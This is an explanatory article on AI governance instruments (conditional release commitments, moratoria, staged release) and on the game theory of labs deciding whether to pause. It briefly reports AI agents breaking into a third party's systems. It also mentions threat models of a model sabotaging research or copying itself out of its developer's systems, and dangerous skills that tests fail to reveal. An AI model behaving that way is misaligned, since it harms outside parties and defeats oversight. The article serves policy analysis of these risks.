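# Conditional release commitments, moratoria and staged release for frontier AI

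## Three ways to hold back a frontier AI model

A frontier AI model is among the most generally capable AI models at the time it is built. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to these models through chat services, programming tools and interfaces that other businesses build on. The general skill that makes a model worth selling may also help a user break into computer networks or make a weapon, and a model that can work for hours by itself may do things nobody asked it to do. Developers and governments have therefore looked for ways to hold back a model until someone has dealt with these dangers.

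There are three main ways to hold back a frontier AI model. A conditional release commitment is a promise to withhold a model until it passes stated tests or until stated safeguards are in place. A moratorium halts a whole class of development or release, for a fixed time or until some condition is met, regardless of how individual models perform on tests. Staged release means releasing a model in steps and deciding after each one whether to continue.

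### From training to general release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns patterns from that data and stores them in its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside the network. In post-training, developers refine the model for particular uses, alternating between training and testing. They then build it into a working system with features such as filters and web access, make the system available, and continue to monitor and update it.

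Tests for danger come in two main forms. A capability evaluation sets the model tasks that measure a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software. In red-teaming, people search freely for ways to make the model misbehave. Developers can begin both during training, well before anyone outside the company uses the model.

The model's first real users are usually the developer's own staff, a stage called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this as making a system available "exclusively within the developing organization" and distinguishes it from development, when a tool exists but does not yet do any work. The developer may then make a limited release to chosen testers or vetted customers, followed by a general release to the public or any paying customer. Some developers also publish the weights. Anyone can then run a copy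 and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

A moratorium can apply at the start of this path, before a training run begins. A conditional release commitment applies before the model leaves the company, and staged release governs how access expands from the first outside users to everyone else. The timing matters because some steps are easier to undo than others. As METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, pointed out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), a company can take a model off its public interface and tell its staff to stop using it, but once the model is trained, its weights exist and somebody may steal them. Intervening earlier can prevent more, but the decision has to be made with less knowledge because nobody can test the model before it exists.

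### The five parts of a conditional promise

A conditional release commitment has five parts. The threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the promise begins to apply. The test is the procedure for finding out whether a model has reached that level. The judge decides what the results mean, and need not be the party that runs the test. The consequence is what the developer must then do or refrain from doing. The rule for changing the promise sets out who may relax it, on what grounds, and whom they must tell.

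METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) contains a similar list for what it calls a responsible scaling policy, a company's statement of how capable a model it is prepared to handle with its current protections. METR's headings are limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Limits, evaluation and response correspond closely to threshold, test and consequence. Protections are the safeguards that let work resume. Accountability covers both outside checks on the developer and orderly changes to the policy. These are worth separating because a company can change the outcome without changing its threshold or test, either by choosing who reads the results or by rewriting the promise after seeing them.

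Such promises belong to a wider class called if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to do Y if a model shows capability X. Y may be added safeguards, a delayed release or a halt to development. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which circulated in 2023 before *Science* published it in May 2024, was an early call for these commitments. Its 25 signatories, who include computer scientists, legal scholars and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, asked the major companies to name the specific safety measures they would take if "specific red-line capabilities" appeared in their systems, and to let independent parties scrutinise the promises. They meant this as a stopgap, and wanted governments eventually to be able to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt development and deployment until adequate protections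 were ready. Several companies have since published frameworks built on if-then commitments, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with safety policies of this general type.

### Karnofsky's worked example

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on conditional commitments in 2023, gave a full example of one in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The example concerns a future model that could replace an expert adviser and talk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction.

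Karnofsky calls the threshold a tripwire. A model reaches it when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing such a weapon. In footnotes, he describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field, and says a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent. He does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

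The test is harder. Ideally, evaluators would recruit people who fit the profile, give them all search engines and textbooks, give some of them the model too, and compare how many succeed with and without it. Nobody can run that experiment, because a participant who succeeded would have made a real weapon. Karnofsky describes easier substitutes. Participants might attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials. A human expert might stand in for the model over a chat channel, which would show which steps advice helps with most. The easiest option is to ask the model questions about the relevant science, which is what most evaluators did in 2024.

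Answering a set of questions is strictly easier than advising a novice from start to finish, so a poor score is some evidence that the model is below the tripwire. A good score is inconclusive, since the model may have memorised similar questions. Even a poor score can mislead, because better prompts, more tools or further training might reveal a skill that the test missed. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that the commitment applies when a model comes near the tripwire and not only when it has clearly crossed it. Anthropic's first policy, for instance, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective computing power and aimed for a sixfold margin below the level of concern, so that training could continue safely during the tests.

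The example is least definite about who judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Karnofsky writes for "a company or regulator" and describes a red team, perhaps from outside the company, that would certify the safeguards only after trying and failing to get past them. He also mentions boards of directors and external auditors. But the commitments that existed when he wrote were voluntary and had little outside oversight, so in practice developers judged their own safeguards. He did not think this could last, and expected that the approach would probably depend on qualified auditors and regulation in the long run.

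Under this example commitment, a developer may deploy a model with the tripwire capability only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the dangerous advice, and may store it only if a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it, which likely means pausing further development once the warning signs appear. The commitment therefore restricts storage, and probably development, as well as release.

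Karnofsky allows an escape clause in the promise, under which a developer may stop complying if a rival that has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model. He quotes sample wording from METR that requires the developer to first exhaust other ways of reducing the risk, and then tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its work is no longer safe. The publicity discourages developers from using the clause, but only if they would admit to using it.

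### Moratorium and staged release in the same terms

A moratorium also has a threshold, but it defines a class of projects rather than a level of model performance. The class might be every training run above a certain amount of computing power or, as in the March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, every system more powerful than GPT-4. Whether a project falls inside the class is judged by whoever declared the halt and can enforce it, which may be one company, several acting together, or a government. If it does, work on it stops. Because a moratorium interrupts work that people want to resume, the rule for changing or ending it matters more than in the other two instruments. That rule may be a date, a condition or a fresh decision.

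A staged release has a threshold at every step. The developer may start with a smaller version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, or with a few users, or with some features switched off. The test is based partly on what early users manage to do with the model and what goes wrong. The developer normally acts as judge and can change the schedule at will. Depending on the results, it widens access, keeps it the same, or narrows it. Bengio and colleagues list staged release in the safety report among the ways to mitigate risk, because it leaves more options open if misuse or unexpected harm appears.

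### Defaults and inconclusive tests

The instruments differ most in their default, meaning what happens when nobody has proved anything. Under a strict conditional release commitment, the developer withholds the model unless the tests clear it. Under staged release, the developer keeps widening access unless someone stops it. A moratorium also withholds models by default, and no test result for a single model can lift it. Looser if-then commitments often reverse the default of a strict release commitment, so the developer proceeds unless a test finds capability X.

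This distinction matters because tests often don't give clear answers. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues observe that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model may show in a slightly different setting what it did not show in the test. They conclude that developers of powerful frontier systems should bear the burden of proving them safe. Developers would do this with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays within set limits. They add that this rule demands little for weak models, whose safety is easy to show. Strong models would be harder to clear, and if no one knows how to show that a model is safe, "withhold unless cleared" amounts to a moratorium on that model.

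There are also arguments for the opposite default, releasing a model unless tests show it is dangerous. The benefits of a new model are hard to predict, delay has drawbacks that no test measures, and some faults appear only in use. OpenAI relied on the last of these arguments in a 2025 post that stressed "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and learning from the results. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, objected that the post tilted OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). Both sides could accept the same tests, but they disagree about what a developer should do when the results are inconclusive.

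A similar disagreement divides supporters of conditional promises from supporters of a moratorium. METR presented its scaling policies as acceptable both to people who want AI development halted and to people who think it too early to worry, since work would stop if tests found danger and continue otherwise. This holds only, in METR's words, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate". METR amended its page on the policies in October 2023 after some readers worried that it would seem to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could achieve one globally and reliably. If tests miss many dangerous models, a conditional promise would allow their release. A moratorium would hold them back, along with every harmless model in the class.

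### What a promise about release leaves out

The instruments also differ in whether they allow training and internal use to continue. A moratorium on training stops the development of new models, though staff may keep using existing ones. A commitment that covers only release restricts neither training nor internal use. If a model fails the developer's own test, the developer can honor the commitment by withholding the model from customers and still start using it internally right away.

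The model may well run with fewer restraints inside the company than it would for customers. Kwon and Casper note that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, trained to comply with any request, and that internal systems may have permission to read the company's code, change experimental code or launch training runs. There is a reasonable case for this, since the users are known employees and the company controls the environment. But METR names three harms that pre-release testing does little to prevent if it starts after internal use does: theft of the weights, misuse by insiders, and the model pursuing aims nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. METR still thinks testing before release is likely to be necessary, but it rejects the idea that a model is safe because it is unreleased.

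The gap may widen. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. One reason is that a model that speeds up AI research may be worth more to its owner as a private tool than as a product. A commitment that applies only at release would never apply to a model that stays internal.

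A promise not to "release" a model still allows the developer to use it internally, and a promise not to "deploy" it may do so too. METR's 2023 example rules out internal use by telling the developer to refrain from deploying the system, "including internally". Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Kwon and Casper, who compared four regulatory frameworks as of January 2026, are less reassured. California's and New York's laws mention internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined, and a US federal bill provides for enforcement only once a system leaves the company.

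| Instrument | What it controls | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional release commitment | Release of one model or version; training and internal use only if the promise names them | Passed tests, safeguards in place, or an escape clause | Usually the developer; possibly an outside evaluator or a regulator |
| Moratorium | A class of training runs, releases or both | A date, a condition or a new decision | Whoever declared it: a developer, a group of developers or a government |
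| Staged release | The users, features or model sizes available at each step | General release, or withdrawal | Usually the developer, after each step |

### Mixed forms

In practice, these forms overlap. A moratorium that ends when safeguards reach a stated standard is close to a conditional commitment applied to a whole class of models. A staged release with a fixed test at each step is a series of small conditional commitments. A conditional commitment can also lead to an open-ended halt. METR suggests that, for the most extreme capabilities, a developer might commit to pausing indefinitely until the science of protection advances enough.

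OpenAI used elements of all three on one model in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, argued for stronger safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, reported that the company had concluded the model did meet the threshold. The company had also suspended certain training runs for two weeks, and some larger runs for longer, after other OpenAI agents broke into a third party's systems. It now planned to release Astra but initially limit access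 to the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Outside red-teamers took part in the testing, but OpenAI set the threshold and decided both that Astra had crossed it and that the new safeguards were good enough for release.

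## Game theory: when a promise to wait holds

Whether a developer keeps a promise to withhold a model depends partly on what it expects its competitors to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such decisions, in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A simple hypothetical game can show why a lab that would rather wait may release anyway, and what kind of promise could change that.

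### Two labs with untested models

Suppose two labs have each finished a model but not its safety tests. Each lab must decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to wait for the tests or release now. The table below shows one lab's payoffs, in arbitrary units that cover profit, reputation and anything else it cares about. The other lab faces the same table.

| | The rival waits | The rival releases |
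|---|---|---|
| The lab waits | 6 | 1 |
| The lab releases | 8 | 3 |

Releasing earns a lab 8 instead of 6 if its rival waits, because the lab has the market to itself for a while, and 3 instead of 1 if the rival also releases. Releasing is better in either case, so the lab doesn't need to predict what its rival will do. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. Both labs reason this way and get 3 each, although they would have had 6 each if both had waited. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a lab in it can sincerely say it wishes everyone would wait and still release.

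An unconditional promise to wait leaves the lab that makes it worse off. Its rival would get 6 for waiting and 8 for releasing, so the rival releases, and the lab that promised gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got without the promise.

Suppose instead that each lab can make a reciprocal promise by signing a statement that reads "I wait if you are bound to wait". If both sign, both must wait, and each gets 6. If only one signs, its condition fails, so it is free to release and does, and each gets 3. A lab whose rival has signed therefore gets 6 by signing and 3 by refusing. Both labs signing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing its choice alone. If the rival refuses, a lab gets 3 whether or not it signs. Signing therefore never leaves a lab worse off, but the labs may still get stuck with neither signing, because neither gains by signing alone.

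The wording needs care because if each promise takes effect only once the other has, the text could mean that both labs are bound or that neither is. A workable text would name a trigger that both labs can check, such as the rival's signature on the same document. The signature must also be binding, or each lab is back to choosing between 6 and 8. Escape clauses in real company policies are also reciprocal, but they free a developer to proceed when a rival does instead of committing it to wait when a rival waits.

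### Breaches that nobody notices

Suppose a lab that has signed can cheat, for instance by quietly selling early access to a few large customers. Let e be the probability that the rival doesn't notice. The cheating lab gets 8 if the rival doesn't notice and 3 if it does, because the rival then releases too. The expected payoff from cheating is 8e + 3(1 − e), or 3 + 5e. Keeping the promise gives the lab 6, so the promise holds only if 3 + 5e is at most 6, which means e is at most 0.6.

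This result assumes that the rival can respond immediately. If the cheater keeps a head start that raises its payoff from 3 to 5 even when the rival catches it, the expected payoff from cheating is 5 + 3e, and the promise fails once e exceeds one-third. A penalty for detected breaches lets the promise hold at higher values of e. With no head start and a three-point penalty, the expected payoff from cheating is 8e, and the promise holds up to an e of 0.75.

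### When an early release also hurts the releaser

An untested release may harm the lab that makes it, through lawsuits, lost customers or a model that the lab cannot control. If this harm cuts the lone releaser's payoff from 8 to 5 and the rest of the original table stays the same, waiting becomes the better reply to a rival that waits (6 against 5). Releasing is still the better reply to a rival that releases (3 against 1).

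The lab's choice therefore depends on how far it trusts its rival. If it thinks the rival will wait with probability p, waiting is worth 6p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 5p, and releasing is worth 5p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 2p. Waiting is therefore at least as good as releasing if the lab is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will wait. Game theorists call this kind of game a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

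Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, generalize this condition in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust, a better result from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss for a lab that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for a lab that exploits it, and a worse result when everybody defects. The last four correspond to the four cells of the table. In the Stag Hunt version, changing any one of these payoffs by one point in the direction that favors cooperation lowers the trust a lab needs from two-thirds to one-half. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, no amount of trust is enough.

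To study a bad case, they assume that companies care only about profit, though they do not believe this. They also assume at least a moderate advantage for whoever comes first, while acknowledging that late entrants to a market often do better. They argue that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the seller, which is why drug companies do not compete by skipping safety tests. In the game's terms, these institutions have already reduced the payoff of 8 to 5 or less.

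### Which game are the labs playing?

Several disputes about AI policy are partly disputes about the payoff from releasing alone. If that payoff is 8, labs need enforcement, meaning a penalty for releasing or an authority that prevents it. If it is 5, they mainly need assurance that the others will wait, and openness about their plans may be enough.

A model that escapes its developer's control would harm the developer and everyone else, so people who take that danger seriously tend to see the situation as a Stag Hunt. If a model instead helps a stranger make a weapon, the harm falls mostly on outsiders, and the payoff stays closer to 8 unless courts or regulators make the developer pay for the damage. Whether voluntary promises can work therefore depends partly on developers' liability and on how likely a loss of control is.

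Public statements by lab leaders fit the Stag Hunt better. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, starts from this exchange. Amodei's reservation could mean that he thinks somebody would still gain by cheating, or only that he is less than two-thirds sure that the others would pause. It is unclear from the quotation which he meant, and the two problems have different remedies.

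The labs may also disagree about the payoffs. Suppose a cautious lab thinks a lone release is worth 5 and its rival thinks it is worth 8. The rival will release regardless. If the cautious lab knows this, it puts p close to zero and releases as well. Askell and colleagues warn that differing perceptions of risk can worsen the problem in this way. Convincing the rival of the danger would then do more good than increasing the cautious lab's concern.

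Whether a promise to wait holds may also depend on the company's time horizon. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game in which unsafe development beats safe development in every round. But each unsafe round adds to the company's own risk of losing all its winnings at the end, and the race lasts nine rounds on average, so unsafe development can still be a poor choice over the whole race.

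### A race in which teams choose how much safety to give up

The two-lab game offers only a yes-or-no choice, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose a safety level between 0 and 1. Any number of teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus "enmity" if a rival's AI succeeds. Enmity is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

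If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. With n teams, it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs a greater risk of disaster. The two effects balance when safety equals μ/(n × enmity). If that number exceeds 1, teams choose full safety.

With μ at 2 and enmity at its maximum, two teams take full precautions, so there is no risk of disaster. Five teams cut their safety to 0.4, which gives a 60 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 20 percent.

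Armstrong and colleagues also found, more surprisingly, that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. In the two-team case with μ at 2 and full enmity, the risk rises from zero to one in three if each team learns its own capability, and to five in twelve if each also learns the other's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. The other patterns have exceptions. For example, adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

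This model covers a single race in which no lab can respond to what a rival has done. A promise to wait relies on such responses, so the model is more useful for understanding the pressure on labs than for predicting how an agreement would fare.

### Racing or keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can respond to each other. Each firm sets its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk does not fall as that firm moves further past the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate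 β with its rival's. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as the safety threshold.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth what it is actually worth. There are three ranges:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, either can be an equilibrium.
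- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The factor 1 − g is the extra speed that racing allows. The lower cutoff multiplies it by what a firm gains when both firms advance together, and the upper cutoff multiplies it by what a firm gains from its own advance alone.

The middle range resembles the Stag Hunt. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Starting from a tie at the threshold, permanent joint pacing is worth 0.400 per unit of initial profit under the paper's formulas, compared with 0.345 for joint racing. Both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. The two-lab game excludes the lowest range, where the firms earn more if both race than if both are certain to pace, so they would not sign a reciprocal promise. The public might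 still want them to slow down, since the model includes only the firms' lost profits in the cost of a disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh also give the closest formal counterpart to "I wait if you are bound to wait". Each firm paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever once either departs. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this arrangement can hold without a contract exactly when joint pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as joint racing. In the two-lab game, this means comparing 6 for joint pacing with 3 for joint racing. The payoff of 8 for racing while the other lab paces is irrelevant because the rival reacts at once.

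If a firm's internal models stay secret for some time before deployment, the firm can cheat and build a lead before its rival responds, which makes the payoff of 8 possible again. In the middle range, with the hazard capped below the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. The delay plays the same role as e in the two-lab game. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outsiders who track research inside a company, could shorten it.

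In the continuing game, information can help firms keep a promise to wait because each learns what its rival is doing in time to respond. Armstrong and colleagues find information dangerous, but they model a one-shot race, where a team that learns how strong its rivals are can only take greater risks. An inspection scheme would ideally report breaches without revealing how close the competitors are, which may be hard when the evidence of a breach is a more capable model.

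### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett turn the reciprocal idea into a procedure for real companies. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses, and other developers are notified and pause too. The developer, possibly with outside help, then contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold, which they suggest setting above the level that triggered the pause.

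The pause covers more than release. Developers stop training and fine-tuning the model that failed, stop developing and deploying similar models, restrict access to similar models already in use, and hold back related research.

This differs from a single company's conditional release commitment because other developers are notified. Under a single company's promise, a lab whose model fails must wait while its rivals carry on, so its payoff is 1 and theirs is 8. The lab also has a reason not to look too hard for failures. If every lab with a similar model must stop, finding a danger puts the finder at much less of a disadvantage relative to its competitors.

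Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in what stands behind the promise.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with a shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
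| Required pausing | Law | A regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing barely changes the payoffs. A pausing agreement adds a fine, but a developer may choose to pay it if it thinks the lead is worth more. A shared auditor has access to every participant's models, so it can check compliance to some extent and make an unnoticed breach less likely. Alaga and Schuett find this version particularly promising as a compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. They think developers would join only if their main competitors also joined and they trusted the auditor.

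Alaga and Schuett also see ways coordinated pausing could go wrong. Developers that agree among themselves to hold back products may break competition law, which is one reason to make the agreement through a third party. If auditors use different standards, a developer that has fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up. All four versions also need a definition of a failed evaluation, which Alaga and Schuett leave to later research. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Response to coordinated pausing*, adds that developers who fear falling behind will want a much clearer account of what they would get in return for pausing.

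### Should one leading lab wait alone?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma version of the two-lab game, a lab that waits alone loses two points and its rival gets five. Customers still get an untested model, but from another lab that may be less careful. Opponents of a lone pause add that the lab would lose revenue, researchers and influence over policy. They also argue that it can pause alone only once, because if nobody followed and it resumed, its next warning would carry less weight.

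Supporters reply that a leading lab is not in the symmetric position shown in the table, because it could stop for a few months without necessarily falling behind. A public halt that involved sacrifice would also show rivals and governments that the lab believes its own warnings, which might raise both their estimate of the danger and their trust in the lab. Rivals who have said they would stop if others did would have to explain why they were continuing.

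In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the risk depends only on the more advanced firm, so a leader that slows down reduces it until the follower catches up. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, the leader gains from pacing briefly even against a rival that never slows. In the middle range it loses, though sometimes not by much. In the example above, a leader with a small lead that slows down until its rival draws level, and then races again, gets 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing throughout. If the rival also turns to pacing when it catches up, the same slowdown starts a lasting period of safety. But if safety research is already far behind, the wait becomes so long that the leader prefers to keep racing.

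In the calibrated model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader can pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. That figure is best read as an illustration because it depends largely on the assumptions that the follower is six months behind and that the catch-up time is 12 months. A lab with a lead of a few weeks would have far less time.

The timing of a firm's stop also affects how far its rival goes. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again, and that the danger comes from developing new technology, not from using existing technology. A firm continues as long as the percentage gain in profit from another step exceeds the risk of disaster from that step. There is a point at which a firm would stop even if its rival had already stopped. If a firm stops there and its rival sees it, the rival stops too. If it stops earlier, the rival continues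 alone for a while, but may still stop before the point the two would have reached together.

Rivalry can lead firms to stop much later. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the risk starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, and a firm's return from its own progress is 0.3. Without a contest for market share, firms stop after about 1.0 unit of development. A contest with a weight of 1 adds 0.5 to the return for firms that are level, and they may then continue to about 3.5 units.

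All this assumes that rivals notice the stop quickly. If detection is too slow, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Trust in the rival matters much as p does in the Stag Hunt. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that would both like to stop at once but suspect that the other may be the kind that never stops. With low trust, they always race to disaster. With intermediate trust, they may stop immediately or race forever, and with high trust, endless racing becomes very unlikely. At intermediate trust, faster detection can make things worse by tempting each firm to let the other stop first, so that the immediate stop fails until detection becomes faster still.

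A pause by one lab is therefore not necessarily futile. It is most likely to work when the lab has a real lead, rivals can see that it has stopped, and the evidence of danger is clear enough that they are close to wanting to stop too. Without these conditions, the pause mostly gives the lead to a rival. A lab that withholds a finished model loses revenue but can keep training, so it gives up less of its competitive position than it would by stopping training. Rivals then have less reason to follow, because they can't tell whether the lab is waiting or building a lead in private.

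### Many labs, states, open weights and unclear tests

More than two labs can build frontier models, and each extra one makes trust harder. Suppose five labs play the Stag Hunt, and a single release removes the other labs' benefit from waiting. A lab must then be two-thirds sure that all four rivals will wait. If it treats their choices as independent, it must be about 90 percent sure of each. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. However, Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* that their argument about stopping extends to any number of firms if each can immediately see when another stops.

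States have aims that a profit model does not capture, including military advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause. It includes the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about the technology. The gap matters because the leading state can pause while still ahead, whereas the trailing state is tempted to cut corners. Governments also set the rules for labs, and can fine a lab that breaks a promise to wait. But a government that believes it is in a race itself may press the lab to break that promise.

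In the models above, each firm has only its own capabilities. But once a developer publishes its weights, every laggard can start from them, and a paused leader may lose in a day the lead it would lose over a year in the model. Retaliation doesn't help, since releasing a second model does not recall the first. Alaga and Schuett therefore ask participants in their scheme not to publish the weights of frontier models, but this does not bind developers outside it.

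The tests in these models are also far clearer than real ones. Fudenberg and Koh's firms always know where the safety threshold lies, and the two labs in the invented game know what counts as waiting. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own analysis. An agreement may have no clear line between keeping and breaking it, and a company may fall short without intending to.

Unclear tests can also make an honest lab look as if it cheated. Suppose this happens with probability f, and the promise then collapses so that both labs release. Keeping the promise is then worth 6 − 3f, and the promise holds only while 5e + 3f is at most 3, where e is the chance of a missed breach. If the chance of a false alarm is 20 percent, the largest tolerable e falls from 0.6 to 0.48.

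## Theory and experiments on who judges a test

Two labs can agree to wait for a test and then disagree about what its result means, even if both believe the tester is honest. A result usually leaves some chance that the model is dangerous, and whether a judge considers that chance small enough depends on what the judge stands to gain and lose. The result itself may also depend on who chose the tester, who paid for the work and whether anybody checked it. Simple arithmetic shows how far judges can differ over an honest result. The best evidence on dishonest results comes from other industries, where researchers could compare testers' reports with independent measurements.

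### One result, three judges

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models for testing and 200 of them are unsafe. The test passes 90 percent of the safe models and 10 percent of the unsafe ones, so 720 safe models and 20 unsafe ones pass. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 20 percent to 20 in 740, or 2.7 percent.

Whether 2.7 percent is low enough depends on the stakes. Let B be the benefit of releasing a safe model, H the harm from releasing an unsafe one, and q the chance that the model is unsafe. Withholding the model brings neither benefit nor harm. Releasing it brings an expected benefit of (1 − q)B and an expected harm of qH, so release is worthwhile if (1 − q)B is at least qH, or equivalently if q is at most B/(B + H).

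Suppose the benefit B is 1 and the harm H is 50. A judge who counts all of both accepts a risk of up to 1/51, or 2.0 percent. A developer that receives the whole benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm counts the harm as 5 and accepts up to 1/6, or 16.7 percent. An official might count only half the benefit, perhaps because the public blames officials for disasters but rarely for products it never saw. That official accepts up to 0.5/50.5, or 1.0 percent.

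After one pass, the developer would therefore release the model and the other two would withhold it, even though all three interpreted the test correctly. If developers released all 740 models that passed, they would count a net gain of 620, but the total harm would be 1,000, against benefits of 720.

Judges can also disagree about how many models are unsafe. The figure of 2.7 percent is based on one model in five being unsafe, but nobody knows the true proportion for frontier models. A judge who thinks it is one in twenty would put the risk after a pass at 0.6 percent, which is low enough for all three judges to release the model. When a developer and a regulator argue about a release, it may be hard to tell whether they disagree about how much harm is tolerable or about how common unsafe models are.

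### A second test, and hidden retries

Suppose a model must also pass a second test with the same error rates, and that its errors are independent of those in the first. Of the 1,000 models, 648 safe ones and 2 unsafe ones pass both. The risk that a model passing both tests is unsafe falls to 0.3 percent, which satisfies all three judges. However, 152 of the 800 safe models are withheld, compared with 80 after a single test.

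| Evidence | Chance the model is unsafe | Developer (limit 16.7%) | Judge who counts everything (limit 2.0%) | Official (limit 1.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| One pass | 2.7% | Release | Withhold | Withhold |
| One pass and one failure | 20% | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Two passes | 0.3% | Release | Release | Release |

The developers gain from the second test too, but only a little. It raises their total from 620 to 638, or about 0.024 for each of the 740 models that take it. A developer would therefore skip the extra test if running it caused losses above 2.4 percent of the value of a safe release, and a few weeks of delay could easily cause a larger loss. The second test is worth about 0.74 per model to the judge who counts everything, because that judge would release nothing without it. So even a developer that wants to know whether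 its model is safe may stop testing long before others would like it to.

The developer can also weaken a test by repeating it. If it can try up to three times and report only the best result, 99.9 percent of safe models and 27.1 percent of unsafe ones will pass at least once. A model with a reported pass then has about a 6.4 percent chance of being unsafe, but an official who doesn't know about the retries will think the chance is 2.7 percent. Requiring passes on two tests helps less than it seems to, because if the developer can try each test three times, the risk after two reported passes is 1.8 percent rather than the 0.3 percent the official would expect. The official would then unknowingly approve models whose risk is well above the official's own limit.

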